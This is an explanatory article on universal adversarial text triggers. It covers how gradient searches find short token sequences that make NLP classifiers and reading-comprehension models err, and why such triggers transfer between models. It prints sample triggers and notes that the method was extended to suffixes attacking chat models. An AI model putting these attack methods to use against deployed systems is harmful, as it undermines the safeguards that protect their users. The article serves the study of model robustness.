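# Transfer of universal text triggers across models, embeddings and architectures

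## What a universal trigger is and how transfer is measured

A universal trigger is a short, fixed sequence of tokens that causes a chosen kind of error in a language-processing model when someone adds it to any input of a task. Tokens are the units of text a model reads, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) defined the idea and gave a first set of examples. One is "zoning tapping fiennes". Placed in front of a favourable film review, it usually makes a sentiment classifier label the review negative, although the words express no opinion about any film.

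The source model is the model on which an attacker searches for a trigger. The trigger transfers if it also works on a target model that played no part in the search. Triggers often transfer, but to very different degrees, and researchers disagree about why.

Universal triggers grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a model get them wrong. An ordinary adversarial example is specific to one input. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) changed a single letter in a news item about Soweto, turning "mood" into "mooP", and a classifier moved the story from world news to science and technology with 95% confidence. The attacker has to search again for the next news item, whereas a universal trigger takes one search and is then put in front of every input.

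### How the search works

Wallace and colleagues wrote the search as a minimisation. Let $M$ be the source model, $x$ an input from the task's data $D$, $s$ the trigger and $y^{*}$ the desired answer, here a label. The loss $L$ is a number that shrinks as the model gives $y^{*}$ a higher probability. The attacker wants

$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\big[L\big(M(s\oplus x),\, y^{*}\big)\big]$$

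where the sign $\oplus$ joins the trigger to the front of the input. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$, an average over all inputs, is what makes the attack universal; take it away and the formula describes an ordinary attack on one text. The average also makes the search harder, because a quirk of any single input is of no use to the attacker.

Tokens are discrete, so the attacker cannot nudge "the" three per cent of the way towards "never" as one can nudge the brightness of a pixel. Running the model on every possible replacement would work but costs one run per candidate. Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced most of those runs with an estimate, which Wallace and colleagues adapted. The model represents the token at trigger position $i$ by an embedding, a vector $v_i$. One backward pass (the computation that training also uses) gives $g_i$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector, averaged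 over a batch of inputs. For a small move, the change in loss is roughly the move times the gradient, so the search gives every token $c$ in the vocabulary, with embedding $v_c$, the score

$$\text{score}(c) = (v_c - v_i)\cdot g_i$$

and puts the lowest scores first.

Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions, the current token sits at (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient is (−3, 1). A candidate at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.7 × (−3) = −2.1, and a candidate at (0.2, −0.4) scores −0.5 × 1 = −0.5, so the first ranks higher. The estimate is linear, so it can be badly off for tokens far from the current one. The search therefore runs the model on the few best-ranked candidates, keeps those that actually lower the loss, and moves to the next position and the next batch.

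That formula uses only the source model's vocabulary, embeddings and gradient. The search does not optimise the trigger for any other model, so transfer needs an explanation.

### Transfer across inputs, models and datasets

"Transfer" has several distinct meanings. One is that a trigger carries over to new inputs, as the word "universal" implies. To test this, the attacker searches for a trigger on one sample of texts and tries it on texts the search never used. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) had already shown the equivalent for images, using one faint pattern that the attacker adds to any picture. A pattern found using only 500 images, less than one for each of the 1,000 classes, changed the label GoogLeNet gave to more than 30% of unseen images.

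A trigger can also carry over to another model, or to a model trained for the same task on another dataset. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) tests these separately, first moving triggers to a different kind of model trained on the same collection of film reviews, and then to a model of the same design trained on a different collection. Wallace and colleagues tested only models that shared a training dataset with the source and left triggers that work across datasets to future work, which limits what can be concluded from their results about why triggers transfer.

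The gradient search for a trigger requires white-box access, meaning full access to the source model's parameters. Because the trigger is universal, anyone can then paste it into a text without such access. Transfer matters because the search no longer requires access to the target model either. Attackers can train their own model on similar data, find a trigger there, and use it against a system whose internals they have never seen. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore protects it much less than its owner might hope. Researchers later applied the same method to chat models, searching for suffixes on open models and trying them on commercial ones.

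### The models in the early cases

Besides sentiment classification, the early cases involve two tasks. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). The usual dataset is SNLI. In reading comprehension, the model reads a question and a paragraph and marks the stretch of text that answers the question. The usual dataset is SQuAD, which has more than 100,000 questions.

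Most of these models start with pretrained word embeddings. The word2vec method, from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), trains a simple classifier to predict the words around each word and keeps the vectors it learns. GloVe learns its vectors from counts of how often pairs of words occur together across a whole corpus. Both methods give each word a single vector, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. ELMo, from *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), computes a word's vector from its characters and the entire sentence.

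The layers above the embeddings vary more. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and updates a memory as it goes, and a bidirectional LSTM reads the text in both directions. An LSTM with an output layer can serve as a sentiment classifier.

The model in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016) aligns the words of one sentence with related words in the other, compares the aligned parts and sums the results, without using word order. It achieved the best results on SNLI with about a tenth of the parameters of other models, according to *Neural Network Models for Paraphrase Identification, Semantic Textual Similarity, Natural Language Inference* (2018). ESIM, the sequential model in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016), also aligns words but first passes each sentence through a bidirectional LSTM, so it takes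 word order into account.

BiDAF, a reading comprehension model from *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016), combines character-based and word-based vectors, refines them using the surrounding words, and then relates the question to the paragraph and the paragraph to the question. *QANet* (Yu, Dohan and colleagues, 2018) replaces recurrent networks such as the LSTM with convolution, which works on a few neighbouring words at a time, and self-attention, which relates every word to every other.

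In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained a large network on unlabelled text to predict hidden words from the context on both sides. They then added a single output layer and trained the whole network on the task at hand, a step known as fine-tuning. BERT's vocabulary splits some words into pieces, such as "scrolling" into "scroll" and "##ing", an example from *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020). A trigger word that is a single token for a GloVe-based source model may therefore become several tokens in BERT.

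### Measures and the yardstick they need

Researchers measure a trigger's success in different ways, and the same trigger on the same model can get very different scores. In an invented example, a model labels 100 sentence pairs whose correct label is always entailment, and the trigger is meant to make it answer "contradiction". Without the trigger, the model gets 88 pairs right. With it, 60 of those become wrong, 5 of the 12 earlier mistakes become right by accident, and 3 others change from one wrong label to the other. Accuracy falls from 88% to 33%, a drop of 55 points. The fooling rate, which is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes, is 68%. If the model now answers "contradiction" on 47 pairs, the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs that yield the desired answer, is 47%.

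Some papers use the same terms for other quantities. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the fooling rate as the share of adversarial examples that fool the target *among those that already fooled the source*. By that definition, an attack that changes 40% of labels on the source and 36% on the target could score as high as 90%. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) also excludes inputs that either model misclassified before the attack. Each definition is sensible, but figures computed under different definitions aren't comparable.

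A raw transfer rate is hard to interpret because some models are easier to fool than others, whatever the source model. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) corrected for this in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, which compared 63 text classifiers. Their attacks were input-specific word swaps, but the correction works for triggers too. For each target model, they trained two copies with identical settings but different random starting values, attacked one copy and tested the resulting adversarial texts on the other. They subtracted the transfer rate between these copies, called the base transfer rate, from the rates they measured with other source models.

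To see what the subtraction does, suppose a trigger found on source model C changes model A's predicted label on 70% of inputs and model B's on 50%, so A looks more similar to C than B does. Suppose also that we train a second copy of each model. Triggers found on one copy of A change 85% of labels on the other copy, while triggers found on one copy of B change 52% on the other.

| Target model | Transfer from C | Base transfer rate | Shortfall |
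|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| B | 50% | 52% | 2 points |

A trigger from C affects B almost as much as a trigger from B's own twin would, but it loses a good part of its effect on A. The 50% on B is better evidence of shared weakness, because A is easy to break.

Subtraction has its own flaw when the base rate is low. If a robust model has a base rate of 12%, triggers from any source can fall short of it by at most 12 points, so even a complete failure to transfer looks like a small loss. Dividing by the base rate would reveal that failure, though the quotient gets noisy when the base rate is tiny. It helps to read any difference alongside the base rates.

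A transfer rate is also easier to interpret next to the error rate that random changes cause. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported transfer between image classifiers and also tested the networks on randomly distorted images. Random noise as strong as the amplified attack caused errors on under 3% of test images, so random noise alone doesn't explain even the lowest transfer rate at that strength, 22%.

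### Two explanations

One explanation locates the cause in the training data. A dataset artifact is a pattern that predicts the answer without the reasoning the task is supposed to require. In SNLI, crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and their habits left traces: according to *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), such traces are enough to classify about two thirds of the dataset correctly. That study ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI),

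$$\text{PMI}(word, class) = \log \frac{p(word, class)}{p(word,\cdot)\,p(\cdot,class)}$$

which is high when a word and a label occur together more often than chance would give. The pattern persists in recent work. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a model that sees only the hypothesis still relies on "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as marks of contradiction. If every model trained on SNLI learns that "nobody" goes with contradiction, then adding "nobody" should mislead them all.

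Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the general form of this idea for images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label $y$ (coded +1 or −1), so that $\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)] \geq \rho$ for some positive $\rho$. It is robust if the correlation stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input, so that $\mathbb{E}[\inf_{\delta} y\cdot f(x+\delta)] \geq \gamma > 0$. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a model learns useful features whether or not they are robust. The presence of "nobody" in a hypothesis is a good example of a useful but non-robust feature, since it predicts the label and anyone can add the word.

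To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered images imperceptibly so that an ordinary classifier mistook each class for a fixed wrong one, relabelled the images with the wrong class, and trained a new network on the result. Every label in that set looks wrong to a person. The new network still classified 43.7% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly, where guessing among the ten classes gives 10%, so the invisible changes must have carried real information about the classes. They then trained five architectures on a relabelled set of this kind. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. Five is a small number, and Ilyas and colleagues say adversarial examples may have other sources too, but the experiment links what networks learn from these changes directly to transfer.

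Training on the same data does not guarantee transfer, however, because an attack that exploits an artifact in the data can transfer only to models able to learn that artifact. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and adversarial examples transferred between the two at a rate above 60%. They then added an artifact to two central pixels, giving them opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A quadratic model can predict perfectly from this pattern, but a linear model cannot use it. Both classifiers were still easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one no longer worked on the other.

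The second explanation is that networks may come to represent inputs alike, agreeing on which inputs resemble each other. They would then respond alike to the same odd string even if it matches no quirk in the labelled data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gave an early version for images, hypothesizing that networks all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same training set. Tramèr and colleagues measured something close to this for two networks that read digits. In the direction of an attack, an image lay on average 1.64 units from the boundary where the first network changed its answer, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 units from the first's, so an attack that goes slightly past one boundary crosses both.

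Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, among six image networks, patterns tended to transfer better between similar designs. Patterns computed for VGG-16 changed 78.3% of labels on VGG-16 itself and 73.1% on the closely related VGG-19. Between less related designs, the rate was as low as 39.2%.

An early image study also tried to vary data and architecture separately. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. At the stronger setting, adversarial examples made for A fooled B 98% of the time and C 43% of the time. The sample of data mattered more than the architecture here, though the networks were small and differed only in layer sizes.

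For text, the two explanations lead to different expectations:

| What changes between source and target | If shared dataset artifacts cause transfer | If similar representations cause transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Transfer collapses, unless the new data contain the same artifact | Transfer survives as long as the models still represent text alike |
| Embedding | Little loss, because the word still goes with the label | Loss that grows with the difference between the embeddings |
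| Architecture | Little loss, if the new design can learn the pattern | Loss between unrelated designs, little between close relatives |

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) draws a distinction that qualifies the first column. It separates fragile features that are pure artifacts of a dataset from fragile features entangled with meaningful ones. Only the pure artifacts should vanish when the data change. "Nobody" may well be the entangled kind, since a sentence about nobody often does contradict a sentence about somebody.

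The explanations also overlap, because training on the same data is one way for two models to end up with similar representations. Wallace and colleagues found that a trigger from GloVe-based models still works on a model that uses ELMo. This suggests that embeddings matter less, but the models were all trained on the same dataset, which could cause transfer either through its artifacts or by giving the models similar representations. The trigger words also appear near the top of the PMI ranking, which is separate evidence for artifacts. Testing transfer across datasets is harder with pretrained models, because two copies of BERT fine-tuned on different datasets still share their starting weights and pretraining text.

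## One-word triggers on natural language inference

Wallace and colleagues showed on three models in 2019 that one well-chosen word is enough to make a model trained on SNLI fail, and that the same word usually makes other models fail too. SNLI is also useful for studying why triggers transfer, because other researchers had already identified which of its words predict the label.

### The task and the attack

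Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built SNLI from photo captions in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. About 2,500 crowd workers saw captions without the photos. For each caption, they wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the examples in the instructions were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The original caption became the premise, and the new ones became hypotheses labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction, respectively. This gave 570,152 pairs.

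The contradiction label depends on a convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Without it, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" could both be true, since there may have been two boats. People applied the convention fairly consistently. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label about a tenth of the pairs, and for 98% of those pairs at least three of the five labels agreed.

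Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of the hypothesis and left the premise unchanged. They searched for the word with an ensemble of two source models, Decomposable Attention and ESIM, both with GloVe embeddings. At each step they averaged the two models' gradients, so a word had to work on both to score well. The search ran on SNLI's development set, separately for each correct label. They then tested the best words on the test set, using both source models and Decomposable Attention with ELMo embeddings, a target model not used in the search.

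| Correct label | Word added | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | Decomposable Attention with ELMo (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| | "nobody" | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| | "championship" | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| | *average loss, five words* | 88.7 points | 89.0 points | 90.3 points |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| | "nobody" | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
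| | "sleeping" | 6.1% | 15.8% | 28.9% |
| | *average loss, five words* | 80.9 points | 63.7 points | 64.1 points |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| | "joyously" | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |
| | *average loss, five words* | 8.0 points | 18.2 points | 19.4 points |

The triggers transferred completely on entailment, where all three models ended below 1% accuracy on average. Wallace and colleagues point out that the unseen model lost the most accuracy, but this means little because that model started slightly higher.

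The neutral and contradiction rows are more informative. In these rows, the two Decomposable Attention models lost almost the same amount of accuracy, while ESIM's loss was clearly different, even though it shared its embedding with one of them. Changing the embedding therefore mattered less than changing the architecture. Wallace and colleagues report only one trained copy of each model and no base transfer rate, so gaps of a point or two could be noise.

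This experiment changes the embedding but keeps the architecture and training data the same. On entailment, the unseen model lost at least as much accuracy as its GloVe counterpart, whereas it should have lost less if transfer depended on how similar the embeddings are. This favours shared dataset artifacts as the explanation, although all three models learned from SNLI.

### Changing the architecture too

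In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) ran the complementary test, searching for trigger words on ESIM alone and trying them on Decomposable Attention, with GloVe embeddings in both. On entailment examples, "nobody" reduced accuracy to 0.06% on ESIM and 0.18% on Decomposable Attention, and "mars" reduced it to 0.1% and 0.3%. Other words transferred much less well. "Whatsoever" cut ESIM's accuracy to 0.6% but Decomposable Attention's only to 43%. On neutral examples, "orangutan" cut ESIM's accuracy from 88% to 12% but Decomposable Attention's only from 80% to 75%. Some of these words exploit a weakness that both models share, while others seem to work mainly on ESIM.

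Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, took words found on the GloVe-based ESIM and tested them on ELECTRA-small, a pretrained network with the same architecture as BERT, after training it on SNLI. The words cut entailment accuracy from 90% to 26% and neutral accuracy from 87% to 26%, but contradiction accuracy only from 91% to 84%. Words drawn at random from SNLI's vocabulary, used as a control, cut entailment accuracy to 71% and barely affected the other two labels. So about 19 of the 64 points lost on entailment can be attributed to adding any random word, and the rest to the choice of words.

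### How to find a giveaway word by counting

Because PMI needs only counts, it gives a way to look for trigger words without any model. Let $c(w,l)$ be the number of times word $w$ occurs in hypotheses with label $l$, $c(w)$ its total count, $c(l)$ the number of words in all hypotheses with that label, and $N$ the number of words overall. Then

$$\text{PMI}(w,l) = \log\frac{c(w,l)\cdot N}{c(w)\cdot c(l)}$$

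Suppose a dataset has 300,000 hypothesis words, 100,000 for each label, and these invented counts:

| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | PMI with contradiction | The same after adding 100 to each count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "man" | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| "nobody" | 2 | 4 | 114 | 1.05 | 0.42 |
| "zebu" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.10 | 0.01 |

For "nobody", the fraction is (114 × 300,000) / (120 × 100,000) = 2.85, with a natural logarithm of 1.05. "Man" scores zero because it does not help predict the label. "Zebu" scores highest on the raw counts, but it appears in only two sentences, which is too few to be reliable evidence. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* therefore adds 100 to every count before computing the score. "Nobody" then has 214 of its 420 counts under contradiction, while "zebu" has 102 of 302, which is close to the one third expected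 by chance.

Wallace and colleagues ranked SNLI's words this way and looked up their triggers, ten for each target label. All ten contradiction triggers are above the 97th percentile, and "nobody" ranks first. Eight of the ten neutral triggers are above the 98th. The entailment triggers vary more. "Least" and "near" are close to the top, but "conspicuous" is at the 22nd percentile and "environments" at the 31st.

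Word counts alone don't easily explain the low-ranked words. "Adoptive" works as a neutral trigger but is only at the 27th percentile, while "siblings" and "brothers" are above the 99th. A model represents words as vectors, so perhaps a rare word gets its effect from common words with similar vectors. None of these studies tested that, but if it's right, the same trigger depends on both dataset artifacts and the model's representations.

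Wallace and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction, picking words by PMI alone and trying them as triggers. With "no" in front of the hypothesis, the entailment accuracy of Decomposable Attention fell to 2.3%. With "tv" it fell to 1.5% and with "naked" to 3.8%. This is stronger evidence than the percentiles, because an attacker who does this needs only the dataset and no source model at all. (The same method explains much less about triggers for reading comprehension.)

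A word that gives away the label can work as a trigger even if it is rare. In SNLI, "nobody" appears in only about 0.1% of contradictory hypotheses, yet adding it as a trigger made Decomposable Attention label 99.4% of entailment examples as contradictions.

### Where the giveaway words came from

The artifacts come from shortcuts workers took when writing the hypotheses. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports that three of the ten frequent words most indicative of contradiction were about sleep. Most captions describe somebody doing something, so a worker can contradict nearly any of them by saying the person is asleep. Four of the other seven words were "Nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty", which deny that anyone, or anyone else, is there. All 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in the paper's count were in contradictory hypotheses.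 "Cat" was also among the ten, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

The other two labels have their own shortcuts. To write an entailed sentence, workers made the premise vaguer, so "guitar" became "instrument" and exact numbers became "at least". To write a neutral one, they added a plausible detail, such as a purpose or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". *Annotation Artifacts* suggests that the instructions encouraged some of this. The instructions' example of an entailed caption contains both "animals" and "outdoors", two of SNLI's strongest words for entailment, and the neutral example adds a purpose ("to catch a stick").

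Poliak and colleagues trained a model that saw only the hypotheses on ten inference datasets. On SNLI it reached 69% accuracy, against 34% for always guessing the most common label. On the later MultiNLI, where workers also wrote the hypotheses but the premises came from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other genres, it reached about 55% against 35%. On three of the five datasets where people only judged ready-made pairs, it did no better than guessing the most common label. This supports the idea that the way people write hypotheses gives away the label, though that is not the only cause, since the model also did well on one dataset that a program had generated from other annotations.

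The models that Wallace and colleagues attacked rely on these clues. *Annotation Artifacts* splits the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which a classifier can label from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it gets wrong. Decomposable Attention scored 92.4% on the easy examples and 69.4% on the hard ones, and ESIM scored 92.6% and 71.3%.

Testing "nothing" and "cats" on a model trained on MultiNLI could help show whether shared artifacts cause transfer, but neither Wallace and colleagues nor Singla and colleagues ran this test. If shared artifacts do cause transfer, "nothing" should still work, because negation is associated with contradiction in MultiNLI too. "Cats" should mostly fail, because "cat" and "tv" look like products of photo captions.

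### Why no word forces "entailment"

The triggers barely changed the models' predictions on contradiction examples in any of these experiments, and the predictions that did change became "neutral". Decomposable Attention predicted "entailment" for 5.1% of contradiction examples before the attack, and for between 0.03% and 2.9% with each of the five best trigger words.

Entailment has telltale words of its own, so this needs explaining. Singla and colleagues tested such words, taking them from artificial examples that they had generated from ESIM itself. Words from its entailment examples lowered accuracy on real contradiction examples only from 79% to about 70%. Words from its contradiction examples, such as "nap", cut accuracy on real entailment examples from 91% to between 2% and 9%. (Their discussion gives the two directions the other way round, but the starting accuracies match this reading.)

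Wallace and colleagues suspect that word overlap is the reason. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes the lexical overlap heuristic, which is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. The heuristic is right that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but wrong if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". Such counterexamples are rare in ordinary training data. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in MultiNLI that support the heuristic and 261 that contradict it. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premises, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

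McCoy and colleagues then wrote test sentences where the heuristic fails. Decomposable Attention and ESIM, trained on MultiNLI, got almost none of them right. This is unsurprising for Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order and so can't tell "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor".

A universal trigger can't exploit this heuristic. The attacker picks one word before seeing any premise, and that word is usually absent from the premise, so adding it to the hypothesis reduces the overlap. If a premise contains all seven words of a hypothesis, prepending a word that isn't in the premise reduces the overlap from 100% to 87.5%.

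Another explanation, from Verma and Agarwal, is that contradictory hypotheses already contain so many giveaway words that one more can't outweigh them. Both explanations could be true. One could test them by attacking only the contradiction examples that contain no giveaway word. Those examples should flip easily on Verma and Agarwal's account but remain hard to flip on the overlap account.

### Does the trigger change the right answer?

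Adding "nobody" may change what a sentence means. Verma and Agarwal give the example "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside". It isn't grammatical, but a reader might take it to mean that nobody is buying anything, in which case the model is right to answer "contradiction".

If a trigger word really changes the correct label, it will "transfer" between any two good models because both will correctly predict the new label. Shared artifacts or representations would not be needed to explain this.

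Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, tested the objection in fact checking, where a model predicts whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Eight of their 18 strongest triggers were negation words such as "nothing" and "nobody". On supported claims, triggers meant to produce "refutes" reduced the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 0.94 to 0.06. They then repeated the search with a second objective of preserving the claim's meaning, as measured by a separate similarity model. This time only one of the 18 strongest triggers was a negation word, and the F1 score under attack was 0.70. So a large part of the original damage seems to have come from triggers that changed the claim's meaning. The similarity model is imperfect, though, and its scores still showed some change of meaning in the second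 set.

No one seems to have relabelled the SNLI examples with the triggers in place, so whether a trigger changes the correct label has to be judged word by word. "Nobody" and "never" could change it, and so could "sleeping", because a sleeping woman can't buy food. "Sad" and "scared" are less obvious cases, but they add a feeling that the premise doesn't mention, so "neutral" could be a fair answer. Even "championship" might pass as an extra detail about a football match.

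The objection doesn't apply to words that leave the sentence's meaning intact. "Tv some men are playing a sport" doesn't deny that men are playing a sport, and neither would adding "cats" or "mars". "Tv" worked on Decomposable Attention. "Cats" and "mars" transferred from ESIM to Decomposable Attention almost perfectly, with entailment accuracy below 1% on both models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues picked "spaghetti" by hand, and it cut entailment accuracy from 91% to 20%. "Joyously" doesn't change the correct label on contradiction examples either, since adding it can't make a false sentence true, but its effect there is small.

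In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) isolated the effect of a negation word by adding "and false is not true" to the end of MultiNLI hypotheses. The phrase is always true, so it doesn't change the correct label. The control phrase, "and true is true", is just as odd but has no "not". The accuracy of a model built on a bidirectional LSTM fell from 70.2% to 57.0% with the control and to 51.4% with the phrase containing "not". Across six models, the phrase containing "not" lowered accuracy by between 3 and 10 points more than the control did.

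That is far less than the 89-point drop that "nobody" causes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Naik and colleagues averaged over all three labels, and pushing a model towards contradiction doesn't lower its accuracy on examples that are already contradictions. Still, it suggests that the largest SNLI drops exaggerate how wrong the models are. "Cats" and "tv" are better evidence for shared artifacts.

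### Training on cleaner data

If artifacts cause the problem, a model trained without them should resist these words. But deleting the easy examples doesn't remove the artifacts. *Annotation Artifacts* points out that if you remove every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a new clue to the label.

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, went about it more carefully. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write new examples and kept only those that didn't strengthen a link between a label and some simple feature, such as a word, the length of the hypothesis or its overlap with the premise. For a feature that occurs $n$ times, a share $\hat{p}$ of them with a given label, they measured the link by

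$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 1/3}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}/n}}$$

On the invented counts above, "nobody" scores about 14 and "zebu" scores 2, so this measure handles rare words without smoothing. Before Wu and colleagues trained their GPT-2 generator to avoid such links, their filter rejected around 85% of its SNLI examples, because the model had learned the crowd workers' habits along with the task.

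BERT trained on the cleaned data scored 82.8% on the hard part of SNLI, a modest gain over the 80.3% it scored after ordinary training. Wu and colleagues did not test universal triggers, so their result provides little evidence about whether "nobody" or "cats" would still work.

Verma and Agarwal trained ELECTRA for one more round on 6,000 examples, half of them with trigger words in front of the hypothesis. Accuracy on examples with triggers recovered from 26% to 90% for entailment and from 26% to 88% for neutral, with only a small loss on ordinary examples. So the weakness isn't built into the network, and a little data can remove it. But they trained and tested on words from the same search, and a fresh search on the retrained model might well find new triggers. After retraining, ELECTRA also did slightly better with triggers than without them on all three labels, so some of the words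 may have become clues to the correct answer.

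## Trigger sentences in reading comprehension

On SNLI, a trigger only has to push a model towards one of three labels. In reading comprehension, the answer is a span of the paragraph, so the attacker has to insert the desired answer into the paragraph and get the model to predict it. Wallace and colleagues did this on SQuAD with sentences of about ten tokens, which they found using one model and tested on three others. The sentences transferred much less evenly than "nobody" did on SNLI, and some of the apparent transfer came from the inserted answer alone, regardless of the surrounding words.

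### The dataset and the attack

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. One paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Many answers are of an easily recognisable kind, with people making up 12.9% of those in the development set, dates 8.9% and places 4.4%.

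Wallace and colleagues arbitrarily chose one desired answer for each of four question types: "to kill american people" for "why", "donald trump" for "who", "january 2014" for "when" and "new york" for "where". The first never appears in SQuAD. They put a sentence containing the desired answer in front of every paragraph and let the search change all the tokens in that sentence except the answer.

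A SQuAD model outputs one probability distribution over the token where the answer starts and another over the token where it ends. If the desired answer runs from position $a$ to position $b$, the loss for one question is

$$L = -\log p_{\text{start}}(a) - \log p_{\text{end}}(b)$$

and the search minimises its average over questions of one type. Wallace and colleagues searched on 2,000 questions that they had kept out of the training data, then tested on the development set. They counted a success only if the model returned exactly the desired answer, so "new york where" would be a failure.

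The source model was a deliberately simple BiDAF that lowercases all text and uses GloVe embeddings. For "who" questions, the trigger search on this model returned "how ] ] there donald trump ; who who did". Each of the three target models differs from the source in one main respect. QANet has a different architecture, one BiDAF uses ELMo embeddings, and another BiDAF builds its word vectors from characters, which changes the tokenization. All four models were trained on SQuAD.

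### Transfer with the bare answer subtracted

A model might return "january 2014" just because a date appears in the paragraph. Wallace and colleagues measured this by inserting only the desired answer. The table gives their attack success rates for the full trigger and for the answer alone, and the difference between the two.

| Question type | Text inserted | BiDAF (source) | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
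|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why (155 questions) | full trigger | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| | answer alone | 0.6% | 3.2% | 12.9% | 0.0% |
| | *gain in points* | 31.0 | 11.0 | 36.8 | 20.6 |
| Who (1,109) | full trigger | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| | answer alone | 13.8% | 14.5% | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| | *gain in points* | 34.5 | 7.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| When (713) | full trigger | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
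| | answer alone | 28.6% | 19.2% | 26.5% | 7.7% |
| | *gain in points* | 15.4 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 10.3 |
| Where (478) | full trigger | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |
| | answer alone | 16.9% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| | *gain in points* | 29.8 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 9.2 |

The "why" trigger is the clearest case of transfer. The ELMo model returned "to kill american people" for half of the "why" questions, against 12.9% for the phrase alone, a larger gain than on the source model. On QANet, the "when" trigger did little more than "january 2014" alone, with success rates of 20.8% and 19.2%, a difference of about 11 questions out of 713. Even on the source model, the date alone accounts for nearly two thirds of the "when" trigger's success.

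Wallace and colleagues write that the triggers "readily transfer" to these models. This is true in that all twelve gains on the target models are positive, so the words around the answer have some effect on models not used in the search. But half of these gains are under 6 points, while the gains on the source model run from 15 to 35. The "who" trigger nearly always fails on the ELMo model.

It is hard to tell from this table whether a new embedding, tokenization or architecture harms transfer most. The "why" trigger works least well on QANet, but the "who" trigger works least well on the ELMo model. There is also no base transfer rate, because Wallace and colleagues trained a second copy of the source model for another purpose but did not report how well a trigger found on the first copy works on the second. Part of the loss between BiDAF and QANet could therefore occur between any two trained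 networks.

### Overfitting to the source model

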